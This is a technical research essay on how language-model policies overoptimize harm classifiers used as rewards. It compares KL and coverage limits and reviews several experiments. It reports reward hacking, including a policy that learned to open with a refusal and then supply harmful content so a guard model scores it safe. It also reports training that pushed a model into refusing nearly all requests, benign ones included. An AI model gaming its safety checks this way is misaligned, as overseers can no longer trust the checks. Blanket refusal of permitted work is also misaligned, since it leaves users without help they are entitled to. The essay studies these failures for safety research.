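Bounding the reward evidently can help a great deal, but it isn't sufficient. The point at which the reward levels off seems to matter just as much. The clipped reward failed as badly as the untransformed one. Its limits follow the running mean, so they may have kept rising with the policy's scores. A sigmoid with fixed limits also failed when Fu and colleagues shifted its steep part to high rewards. The policy learned slowly at first and overoptimized later.

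The benefit also varied with the model and the training algorithm. On a second dataset, PPO with the untransformed reward collapsed for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen3 4B improved steadily with or without the sigmoid. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and has no critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards. Fu and colleagues think very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable.

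If they are right, some of the gain comes from steadier training, so limiting the reward can help without making the proxy more accurate. They support this explanation with a theorem that bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, however, the bound is one million, so the theorem alone explains little. They also report that the sigmoid hardly improved the best win rate reached during training. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, which makes the choice of when to stop less critical. This resembles the wider range of β in the example above.

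### How a saturated score weakens training

The harm score's sigmoid is steepest at log-odds of zero. Its slope is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5, 0.0099 at 0.01 and 0.0001 at 0.0001. At β = 0.2, an improvement from 0.01 to 0.0001 offsets the penalty on only 0.05 nats of KL, so the penalty limits further changes to the policy. This saturation protects against errors at the top of the ranking, but it also stops RL from removing harm that the classifier could still detect there.

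The harm score is just as flat near 1 as near 0. On a very provocative prompt, an update that lowers the log-odds of harm from 4.6 to 2.3 lowers the score only from 0.99 to 0.91. RL gets a weak signal even though the classifier's odds of harm have fallen tenfold.

Centring the sigmoid on a reference answer, as Fu and colleagues do, would strengthen this signal. If the reference answer has log-odds of 4.6, the same update raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.91. On harmless prompts, though, centring would undo the protection. If the reference answer has a harm score of 0.01, an answer scoring 0.0001 would raise the reward from 0.50 to 0.99, and RL would again strongly reinforce differences among texts that the classifier scores as harmless.

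A pass/fail verdict is the extreme case of a bounded score. If the classifier flags 1% of outputs on a prompt and the training program samples eight at a time, all eight pass in 92% of cases. They then receive the same reward, which gives no information about which of them is better.

The training algorithm can also undo the saturation. GRPO usually divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. When eight answers all score below 0.01, this division enlarges their differences to the same scale as those between harmful and harmless answers. A developer who relies on the flat part of the harm score to prevent overoptimization would have to turn off this division.

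## Third view: KL is a poor common measure for harm

The first two views differ on the shape of the curve when judged harm is plotted against KL. The third view is that KL is the wrong horizontal axis. Two policies can have the same KL from the reference policy but produce very different amounts of harm, so equal KL may not be a fair basis for comparing best-of-n with RL.

Gao and colleagues gave two reasons for this warning in the paper where they fitted the KL curves. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward, so they raise KL without changing the proxy or gold score. A tiny, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Later work has often compared methods on KL anyway. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, for example, uses KL to measure the degree of optimization for both best-of-n and PPO.

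The first reason concerns the side effects of training, which can account for most of a trained model's KL. The second matters especially for harm because the worst harms are often rare.

### How far a rare harm can grow within a budget

Suppose that the reference policy gives working instructions for a weapon in 0.1% of its answers to some prompt, and that optimization changes this share to q. The cheapest way to do so leaves all other relative probabilities alone, which costs the two-coin KL:

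KL = q · ln(q/0.001) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/0.999)

Removing the harm completely (q = 0) requires a KL divergence of −ln 0.999, or 0.001 nats. Raising its rate to 22% requires 1.187 − 0.193, or 0.99 nats. A budget of 1 nat therefore allows both a policy that never writes the instructions and one that writes them in 22% of its answers.

| KL budget (nats) | Largest share of a harm that starts at 0.1% | Largest share of a harm that starts at one in a million |
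|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 53% | 26% |

If a harm starts out a thousand times rarer, the 1-nat ceiling falls only from 22% to 9.5%. This is because raising an output from a tiny probability p to a small share q takes about q · ln(q/p) nats (an approximation from Kwa and colleagues), so p matters only through its logarithm. A 1-nat budget would keep a harm below 1% only if the reference policy wrote it less than about once in 10⁴⁶ answers.

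These are worst cases, which an optimizer reaches only if the classifier gives the harmful texts its best scores. But a KL budget is supposed to protect against such errors, and for rare harms it does little unless it is very small.

A KL limit absolutely rules out any text that the reference policy never writes, because a policy that sometimes writes such a text has infinite KL. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) say that KL limits also keep very bad outcomes very unlikely if they were unlikely under the reference policy. The table shows how weak that protection becomes once the budget reaches 1 nat.

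People who hold this view mainly worry that the reference policy is only an imitation of writers we trust. Suppose a careful person would never write the weapon instructions, while the reference policy writes them 0.1% of the time and otherwise matches the person. The person's KL from the reference policy is only 0.001 nats. An unchanged policy's KL from the reference policy is zero, but its KL from the person is infinite. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference policy without staying close to the person it imitates.

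Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about an idealized imitator that predicts people's actions by Bayesian reasoning. In a situation unlike any in its training data, such an imitator can't rule out simple behaviours that the people would never show. An RL policy can exploit this to get nearly the maximum reward, and the bound on the KL it needs doesn't depend on the amount of training data. The researchers think current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they report a milder version in a language model they fine-tuned with RL.

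### The general bound, and budgets averaged over prompts

Pinsker's inequality covers every kind of output at once. If a set of outputs has probability p under the reference policy and q under the optimized one, then

|q − p| ≤ √(KL/2)

Mroueh's limit on reward gains, from the section on ideal RL, has the same form. The inequality is nearly exact when p is close to one half, but very loose for rare harms. At 1 nat it allows an increase of 71 percentage points, although a harm that starts at 0.1% can actually rise by only 22 points. At 2 nats or more, it allows any change. But it is useful because a developer can apply it without knowing p.

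Both calculations concern one prompt. The usual RL penalty averages KL over a distribution of prompts, as *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) sets out, so a policy can use most of its KL budget on a few prompts. Suppose a policy matches the reference policy on 99 prompts out of 100, but on the last prompt always gives a harmful answer that the reference policy gives once in 20,000 attempts. Its KL is 9.9 nats on that prompt and only 0.099 nats on average. A separate limit for each prompt would prevent this, but would also stop ideal RL from using more KL on provocative prompts, which gave it its advantage over best-of-n.

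Training programs also estimate the KL penalty from samples, which may contain no example of the harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem for a penalty computed on the base model's outputs. A batch of B samples misses an event of probability μ with probability (1 − μ)^B, so a batch of 256 has a 77% chance of missing a harm that appears in 0.1% of outputs. The RL penalty in this comparison is computed on the current policy's outputs, so the estimate starts to reflect the harm once the policy produces it more often.

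### Equal KL, different worst cases

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, a fact Sriraman and Block use in their proofs. A KL budget alone doesn't set this limit. Best-of-6 has a KL of 0.96 nats if no scores tie, and it can raise the probability of a harm from 0.1% to at most 0.6%. Another policy with the same KL could raise it to 21%.

The next table takes four measures of how far best-of-6 moves from the reference policy. For each, it shows how common the harm could become under any policy that moves no further by that measure:

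| Measure | Value for best-of-6 | Largest share of a harm that starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation: largest change in the probability of any set of outputs | 0.58 | 58% |
| KL | 0.96 nats | 21% |
| Coverage: average factor by which the returned outputs became more likely | 3.27 | 4.9% |
| Largest factor for any output | 6 | 0.6% |

Total variation is the worst of the four, because it allows the same increase in probability even for a harm the reference policy never writes. Cohen and colleagues reject it for regularization even when the reference policy imitates the trusted writer perfectly.

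Best-of-6 can make an output at most six times as likely as it is under the base model. A trained model has no such built-in limit, so at the same KL it can amplify a rare harm much more. Whether it does depends on the classifier's errors and on the training.

### Limiting coverage instead of KL

Coverage is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the optimized policy's outputs, and KL is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. An unchanged policy has a coverage of 1. Coverage minus 1 is the chi-squared divergence, which some papers define with an extra factor of 1/2.

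Coverage works well with learned scores because it limits how much their errors can grow. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the harm score on the reference policy's outputs, and C the coverage of the optimized policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error on the optimized policy's outputs is at most √(C · ε²). No similar bound holds for KL, since a policy with a small KL can still be much more likely than the reference policy to produce a few outputs on which the classifier is badly wrong.

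*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues) uses this idea to explain when best-of-n fails. It bounds how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy in true reward, using the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws make it more likely that at least one is good. The other grows as √(n · ε²), because more draws also turn up more of the proxy's errors. Even with the best n, the bound shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves ε. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.03 gives a shortfall of up to 0.10 for best-of-n, compared with 0.03 for the best possible method.

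Harm labels are an exception. If every output is either harmful or harmless, the ideal policy is the reference policy restricted to harmless outputs, which makes all of them more likely by the same factor. In that case, best-of-n with a well-chosen n nearly matches the best possible guarantee. A developer still has to find that n, and judged harm can rise if n is larger.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces RL's KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. The optimum is

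π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor grows in a straight line with the reward, whereas the tilted policy's grows exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it never exceeds 11, while the tilted policy's can approach exp(10), or about 22,000. (The two penalties differ, so equal β doesn't mean equal drift.) To sample from this policy, the system draws n outputs, uses them to estimate λ, and then accepts outputs with probabilities proportional to their factors. Here β controls the drift and n only the accuracy of the sampling, so extra draws can't cause further overoptimization. In best-of-n, one number does both jobs.

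With the previous section's classifier, whose best-scoring 1% of outputs is 20% harmful, best-of-64 leaves 10.0% of answers harmful. The chi-squared optimum for minus the log-odds, with β = 1, leaves 2.1% harmful at a KL of 0.40 nats, while ideal RL on log-odds already leaves 3.3% at 0.27 nats. The protection depends on β, because a small enough β concentrates the policy on the faulty 1% here too.

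In the paper's experiments, the pessimistic method's advantage over best-of-n varied with the task and the reward model. On GSM8K with the small model Phi-3-Mini and the OASST reward model, best-of-8192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% and the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With ArmoRM, a better reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy on the same problems by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. On the harder MATH problems, the pessimistic method gained more than best-of-n with ArmoRM, 26.7% against 21.7%, but the two were almost level with OASST. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

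In a reply to this paper, which Block co-authored, Sriraman and Block call the choice of chi-squared "somewhat ad hoc" because it follows from measuring the proxy's squared error. They instead count how often the proxy and the gold measure disagree about which of two outputs is better. Under this measure of error, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

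One way to stop overoptimization at large n is to penalize only the probability that an output gains beyond M times its original value. The resulting policy picks at random from the best-scoring 1/M of outputs, which is threshold rejection sampling with an acceptance rate of 1/M. It can raise the probability of a harmful output from 0.1% to at most M times 0.1%, however many outputs the system draws.

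### Coverage control after a filter

Wachi and colleagues apply coverage to systems that first filter outputs and then select among those that pass. Let κ be the harmful share of the passing outputs, and C the coverage of the final policy relative to random choice among them. Their theorem states that

|harmful share after selection − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the factors by which selection changes each output's probability. The result holds for any selection method, including selection by the harm score.

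In the running example, κ is 1.16%. Random choice among passing outputs has a coverage of 1, and the harmful share stays at 1.16%. The share could rise as high as 4.5% at a coverage of 1.1 and 11.8% at a coverage of 2. Even moderate selection could multiply the remaining harm tenfold if it favoured the harmful outputs.

The theorem also limits decreases, but only weakly. A policy that removed every remaining harmful output would need a coverage of only 1.012. The obstacle is a lack of information, since the filter has already passed these outputs and the coverage limit doesn't identify them. Wachi and colleagues therefore say that coverage control limits amplification but can't correct the filter's mistakes. It also doesn't guarantee a safer result than plain selection, which was safer in one of their experiments.

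### What KL is still good for

The objection is to using KL to compare methods. Within one method, KL works well, as the smooth trends in Gao and colleagues' experiments show. A developer who always uses PPO with similar settings can reasonably use KL to decide when to stop training.

KL is also much easier to estimate than coverage. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers generally can't compute the KL between two language models exactly and can only estimate it. Gui and colleagues warn that even estimating it may be extremely difficult. Coverage is harder still to estimate because it averages the probability ratios instead of their logarithms, so a few huge ratios can dominate the result. If the log ratio follows a normal distribution and the KL is 5 nats, estimating KL to within about 10% takes around 40 samples, while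 estimating coverage equally well takes about 2.2 million.

The choice between KL and coverage matters less when no output's probability changes by a large factor, because KL is then about (coverage − 1)/2. For best-of-2, KL is 0.19 and (coverage − 1)/2 is 0.17, but for best-of-64 they are 3.2 and 15.6.

A KL budget also still has its other purpose, protecting the model's general abilities, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives as the usual reason for having one. But it prevents wholesale damage better than partial damage. Gui and colleagues point out that policies with the same KL can behave in radically different ways, and in their experiments the estimated KL didn't reflect large differences in answer length.

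A comparison at equal KL can also reveal a fault in training. Best-of-n comes close to ideal RL under the assumptions of Yang and colleagues, so PPO's much higher KL in Gao and colleagues' experiments is due to how PPO was trained rather than to a limit of RL. This helps developers, but it doesn't show which method leaves less judged harm for the same loss of usefulness.

### Comparisons that don't need KL

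Plotting judged harm against the harm score shows how much real improvement each method gets from the same apparent improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike than on a KL axis. For harm, the plot must use the same form of the score for both methods, since equal average log-odds don't imply equal average harm scores. If the classifier only gives a verdict of flagged or not flagged, best-of-n and ideal RL with the same flagged rate on a single prompt are the same policy, so they fall at the same point on the plot. If a trained model has more judged harm at that flagged rate, it has learned to write harmful text that the classifier misses more often. The plot also avoids the ceiling that verdicts put on KL, which makes all large values of n fall at almost the same point on a true KL axis.

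Lost helpfulness is closer than KL to what a developer wants to limit. If two policies both have 1% judged harm, but one refuses 2% of innocuous requests and the other refuses 20%, the first is clearly better, whatever their KLs. The helpfulness measure must be one that neither method optimized, for the same reason that judged harm can't come from the optimized classifier.

Compute matters because the two methods use it at different times. Best-of-4 generates three extra outputs for every answer, while RL uses its extra compute during training. If training takes as much compute as 3 million generations, RL uses less in total than best-of-4 after a million answers, leaving aside the compute needed to run the classifier.

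All three comparisons can still miss rare harms if they test too few answers. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in less than 0.1% of answers, raters would have to judge about 3,000 answers and find no case of it.

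## Does judged harm rise again as the classifier score improves?

The first two views differ on whether judged harm, after its initial fall, rises again or stays at a floor. An experiment could decide between them by optimizing a harm score in several steps and using a separate judge to measure harm at each step. Few published studies do this, but several come close. In most of them, judged harm fell and stayed down, while refusals and other side effects often increased. The main exceptions are a system that combined a guard model with a separate reward for helpfulness, and some RL runs on which the judges disagreed.

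### Toxicity filters and human raters

In 2021, two years before Llama Guard, Welbl and colleagues studied a 1.4-billion-parameter language model that continued sentences from the web. They reduced its toxicity in three ways, alone and in combination. First, they removed from the training data any documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, then trained the model from scratch on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the documents. Second, they filtered the model's outputs by drawing up to four, as the first section described. Third, they steered the model's internal activations away from toxic text as it wrote.

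Of the three, only the output filter resembles best-of-n. With at most four draws, its KL can't exceed 0.64 nats on any prompt. The filter relied on a classifier built on BERT, a small language model from Google, so that Perspective could act as a separate judge. For each prompt the researchers generated 25 continuations and checked whether Perspective scored at least one of them above 0.5. The table shows how often it did:

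| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Both filters and steering | 8% | 1% | 0% |

Human raters then judged 300 continuations for each method. The researchers included many texts with high Perspective scores and used weights to correct for this. As the average Perspective score fell, the average toxicity judged by the raters also fell, largely monotonically. It did not rise even with the strongest combinations of methods.

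The score did become less informative at the high end. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters judged a smaller share toxic as the interventions got stronger. With the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false positives, and many mentioned social groups. With the strictest training filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

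A classifier with constant error rates would produce the same pattern. At the running example's error rates, two thirds of flagged outputs are harmful when 10% of all outputs are harmful, but only 15% are when the overall share falls to 1%. The growing disagreement therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to exploit Perspective. It also doesn't support the first view, because it comes from the classifier flagging harmless text, and judged harm can rise only if the classifier gives good scores to harmful text.

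False alarms cause a different problem, because they lead the filter to remove harmless text. The strictest training filter raised the model's loss to about that of a model a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The original model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women. Among ethnic groups, performance fell most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted better than text about European Americans. The filters also widened an existing gap in performance between tweets in African-American English and tweets in white-aligned English.

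These coverage measurements come mainly from the training filters. For output filters, loss per token can fail to show even severe bias, as the section on the KL cost of best-of-n explained. The share of continuations that raters judged grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt changed by at most four percentage points.

Welbl and colleagues doubted that further optimization would help, because Perspective's scores were already so low that they couldn't tell whether lower ones would reduce human-judged toxicity or only worsen the side effects. This is closer to the second view than the first. But the output filter moved the model by less than one nat of KL divergence, and overoptimization against reward models often becomes visible only at larger n, so the experiment can't rule out a later rise.

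Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to avoid losing text about minorities by improving the classifier. They trained it on about 1.8 million human-labelled comments and designed it to raise fewer false alarms on text about social groups. They then used it as the reward for RL on GPT-2, with a KL penalty. Their method reduced toxicity more than earlier methods did on automatic metrics, but human raters might not agree.

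### A helpfulness reward behind a guard threshold

Many systems use a guard model only to discard outputs and let another model choose among the rest. Wachi and colleagues studied this arrangement in theory and in an experiment. Their system draws N outputs, discards those the guard rejects, and returns the remaining output that a separate reward model scores highest. If the guard rejects all N, the system gives no answer.

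The outputs that pass include safe ones and harmful ones the guard missed, and these compete on reward. Pick any reward level t. Let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the guard and has a reward above t, and let b be the same probability for a harmful draw. The system is certain to return a harmful output if no safe passing draw exceeds t and at least one harmful passing draw does. Therefore

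probability of a harmful answer ≥ (1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ

The first term is the probability that no safe passing output exceeds t. The second term, which is subtracted, is the probability that no passing output, safe or harmful, exceeds t. The same argument with safe and harmful outputs swapped gives an upper bound.

Suppose that 1% of draws are harmful, pass the guard and have a higher reward than any safe output. Then a is 0 and b is 0.01, and the system returns a harmful answer at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. A more accurate guard only increases the number of draws needed to reach these rates. If such outputs make up one draw in 1,000, the chance of a harmful answer still reaches 95% by about N = 3,000. At large N, whether the highest-reward outputs that pass are harmful or safe matters more than how many harmful outputs pass.

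Wachi and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which 39% of draws were safe and passed the guard, 1% were harmful and passed it, and the guard rejected the rest. The safe outputs had the higher true reward, but the reward model's errors were five times larger on the harmful ones. The harmful share of answers rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. Drawing more samples is not dangerous in itself, since the harmful share fell to zero by N = 32 when the errors were equally large for both groups.

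Their experiment used 714 requests from three collections of harmful prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses to each. Llama Guard 3 rejected every response with a harm score above 0.05, and the reward model Beaver ranked the rest. The judge was the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. In a second run, the researchers replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork. In a third, they kept Beaver but replaced Llama Guard 3 with another guard model, ShieldGemma.

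They divided the harmful answers into two groups. In unsafe-only exposure, every response that passed the guard was harmful, so the ranking could not have produced a safe answer. In a competitive win, safe responses also passed, but a harmful one had a higher reward. The percentages below leave out requests that got no answer:

| Guard and reward model | N | Harmful answers | Unsafe-only exposure | Competitive wins |
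|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, either reward model | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

More draws made it more likely that at least one safe response passed the guard. Competitive wins more than cancelled this benefit with Beaver, but not with Skywork. The responses and the guard's decisions were the same in both cases, so the reward model determined whether harm rose or fell.

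A larger N also lets the system answer more of the difficult requests, which can raise the harmful share without exploitation. Stroebl and colleagues found this effect for computer programs. With ShieldGemma, the system gave no answer 14% of the time at N = 1 and 1% at N = 256. Wachi and colleagues controlled for this by also picking at random among the responses that passed. Selecting by Beaver's reward produced more harm than picking at random, and the gap widened as N grew.

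The rise with Beaver is real overoptimization, but the system optimized the helpfulness reward and used the harm score only as a threshold. Raising N therefore improved the helpfulness reward. Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, which trains separate models for reward and harm. A reward model that doesn't account for harm may well score an answer that complies with a dangerous request above a polite refusal. Ranking the responses that pass the threshold by harm score instead should usually favour the refusal.

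The theorem would still apply if the system did rank by harm score. Judged harm would then approach 100% if harmful texts got the best scores, which is an extreme form of the first view. The experiment does not show whether Llama Guard 3 makes this error. The results for random picks fit the second view better. On these requests, judged harm fell no lower than roughly 9% under a strict threshold, and it rose well above that only when a second objective was added.

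### RL on verdicts and the retreat into refusal

In RL, the policy can also change what it writes, and the easiest way to get a safe label from a guard model is often to stop answering. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a family of guard models, demonstrates this. The developers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on harmful prompts. The reward was 1 if their guard model labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. They kept only prompts for which eight sampled responses included both safe and unsafe ones, since the policy learns nothing when every response gets the same reward.

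To avoid grading the policy with its own reward, they used two other judges: the guard model WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model. The test set contained 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. A second training run used a different reward, which came from a helpfulness model and imposed a large penalty on unsafe responses and a smaller one on refusals. These are the results with the model's reasoning mode turned off:

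| Training | Unsafe responses, Qwen3-235B | Unsafe responses, WildGuard | Refusals | Win rate on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 35.3% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard verdict only | 0.3% | 0.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Helpfulness with penalties | 13.5% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

Training on the verdict alone almost eliminated harm according to both judges, because the policy refused nearly everything. Even if the refusal rate covers both harmful and benign prompts, the policy must have refused at least 64% of the benign ones. With the reasoning mode on, refusals rose from 6.5% to 95.2%. Scores on mathematics and programming tests hardly changed, so ability tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

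This result is below the minimum that the second view predicts for ideal RL. If 52.5% of responses are harmful and the guard has the error rates of the running example, reweighting the original model's outputs leaves at least 10% harmful. Actual training reached 0.3% because it replaced the text instead of reweighting it within each group, and almost any judge would rate a refusal as safe. The side effects of training can therefore reduce judged harm as well as increase it.

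Whether this counts as overoptimization depends on the gold measure. If the gold measure is harm alone, the policy improved. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a broader measure for models that process images and text. Its judge, which played no part in training, counts an answer as hacking if it refuses needlessly, falls back on a short stock refusal or, to look safe, is much less helpful than a reference answer. Correctly refusing a risky request doesn't count as hacking. By that standard, the policy trained on verdicts alone hacked its reward on most benign prompts.

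A moderate KL budget wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. Raising the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6% requires only about 1.8 nats if training changes nothing else. That is far less than the 6.9 nats needed to always give one rare refusal, as calculated in the first section, because the policy already refused often, in many different wordings.

The run with the helpfulness reward kept the model useful but left more harm. The measured harm also depended heavily on the judge. WildGuard counted two thirds as many unsafe responses as Qwen3-235B before training, but only a seventh as many afterwards. If Qwen3-235B is right, most of the remaining harm was of a kind that WildGuard misses. But Qwen3-235B may just be stricter about borderline answers, which would make up a larger share of what remained after training.

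Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAVeR²* that rewarding a reasoning model with a single safety grade for its whole response leads to reward hacking. Their experiments include six runs with such a reward, one with PPO and one with GRPO on each of three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Llama Guard judged the answers to several sets of harmful prompts. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers judged safe rose from 53% to 98% with PPO and 99% with GRPO. All six runs produced safer answers than the original models on every test of answer safety, which gives the claim of reward hacking little support.

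In one of the six runs, the model's reasoning became less safe, which ordinary safety tests don't examine. On a benchmark that assesses both the answer and the reasoning before it, PPO raised the 14-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 85% to 98% but lowered its score for safe reasoning from 38% to 12%. The reasoning score rose in the other five runs, so the drop may be chance rather than a general effect of the reward.

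Refusal of harmless requests was a more consistent problem. Sun and colleagues propose a four-part reward, with one part for useful answers. The model they trained with it still refused 48% of harmless requests in tests of over-refusal, up from 5% before training. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 22%, but the average share of safe answers fell from 99% to 96%.

### RL on a harm probability

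*Jev-as-a-Reward* comes closest to a direct test of the first view, because it used a harm score as the main reward and measured the result with several other judges. Jev is a commercial judge that answers fixed yes-or-no questions with a probability. The experimenters used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal, which discouraged the policy from refusing everything.

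The experimenters mainly looked at "passed harm", the share of all responses to harmful prompts that another judge labels harmful but Jev passes with at least 93% confidence. They compared this share in the first 50 training steps with the share in steps 150 to 299. It should grow if the policy learned to exploit Jev's errors.

Passed harm, as judged by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven of them. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. According to a second judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, passed harm fell in ten of the 11 runs. The harm that Jev caught usually fell even faster. The same pattern appeared in three runs with weaker or stronger optimization.

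The result changed when the experimenters cut Jev's probability at 0.5 and used the verdict as the reward. In both Llama runs of this kind, passed harm rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. This is consistent with the second view, which is at its strongest for verdicts. It predicts that passed harm can grow even while judged harm falls, because passed harm is only part of judged harm. For example, on a prompt where 90% of outputs are harmful, the classifier from the running example at first passes a tenth of those, or 9% of all outputs. Ideal RL on verdicts removes all flagged outputs, which raises passed harm to 49% of outputs. Judged harm falls from 90% to the same 49%, because the only harmful outputs left are those that pass.

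Tests on separate benchmarks show what happened to judged harm as a whole. The table gives the results for Llama at the end of training, with two runs for each reward. HarmBench gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded. StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, has its own grader, for which 0 is harmless and 1 fully harmful. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look suspicious, and the last column gives the share of comparisons on ordinary instructions that the trained model won against the original:

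| Reward | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 0.018 | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 0.009, 0.013 | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev's verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 0.021, 0.022 | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 0.046, 0.031 | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
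| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 0.004, 0.006 | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

On HarmBench, every reward left the model safer than before. On StrongREJECT, the model became slightly more harmful with Jev's verdict and clearly more harmful with WildGuard's probability. Both increases were small, and the larger one, with WildGuard, equals about nine more fully harmful answers to 313 requests. Results often varied more between checkpoints of the same run than between rewards.

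The training signal could plausibly explain the verdict's weaker results. When the verdict was the reward, all eight sampled responses received the same reward on 92% of harmful prompts, compared with 70–75% when the probability was the reward. On the remaining prompts, the differences in reward were about seven times larger with the verdict, so the policy learned from rare, large corrections. The rise in passed harm was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where harm is especially difficult to judge, and gpt-oss's judgments showed no significant change on those prompts.

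The WildGuard runs are the best example of a policy gaming a harm score. Passed harm, as judged by gpt-oss, rose in both runs, and in one of them the increase from 0.95% to 2.01% was significant. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. They resemble the dangerous answers full of disclaimers that get the best scores from the hypothetical classifier in the first view. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 responses that refused and then complied as unsafe, and its count of passed harm stayed flat.

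Rewarding only safety and non-refusal also made the models less useful. With Jev's probability as the reward, the trained Llama models lost most comparisons with the original, even though they didn't refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other. Adding a reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts more than recovered the loss on Llama and recovered much of it on Qwen. With this addition, attack success on HarmBench stayed at or below its earlier level in three of the four runs.

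### How far to trust the judges

Most of this evidence relies on a second classifier as the judge, and *Jev-as-a-Reward* includes human ratings showing that such judges err in both directions. Two annotators examined 200 responses from late in two of the Llama runs with the probability reward. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13% received a final human label of "harmful" (95% interval 5% to 23%). Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss overstated the amount of harm in responses Jev had passed by a factor of seven to nine. If the same held in the runs that used Jev's verdict as the reward, the rise of about 1.6 points would be only about 0.2 points by human judgment. Nobody audited those runs or the WildGuard ones, so the true figure could be larger.

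Other judges can also miss the harmful responses that the classifier misses. Of 267 human-labelled harmful responses in a test set, Jev confidently passed 30. WildGuard confidently passed 16 of those 30, and Llama Guard 3 passed 15. If its errors were independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have passed only about three. In the audit, annotators found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and two stronger general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of them.

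A flat or falling curve of judged harm is therefore weaker evidence when a guard model judges the harm than when people do. But the annotators often disagreed too, and they never both labeled a response harmful if Jev had confidently passed it, so many of the shared misses may be borderline cases.

### Where this leaves the three views

No study here traces the full curve that the first view predicts, in which judged harm falls and then rises as a harm score improves. The closest evidence comes from training on WildGuard's probability, which shows that a policy can learn to write harmful text that a guard model misclassifies. But the rise in judged harm was small, and two of the four judges didn't detect it. Wachi and colleagues found a clearer rise, but they maximized a different reward. The first view is therefore right that the mechanism exists, but its prediction of how much harm would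 return is unproven.

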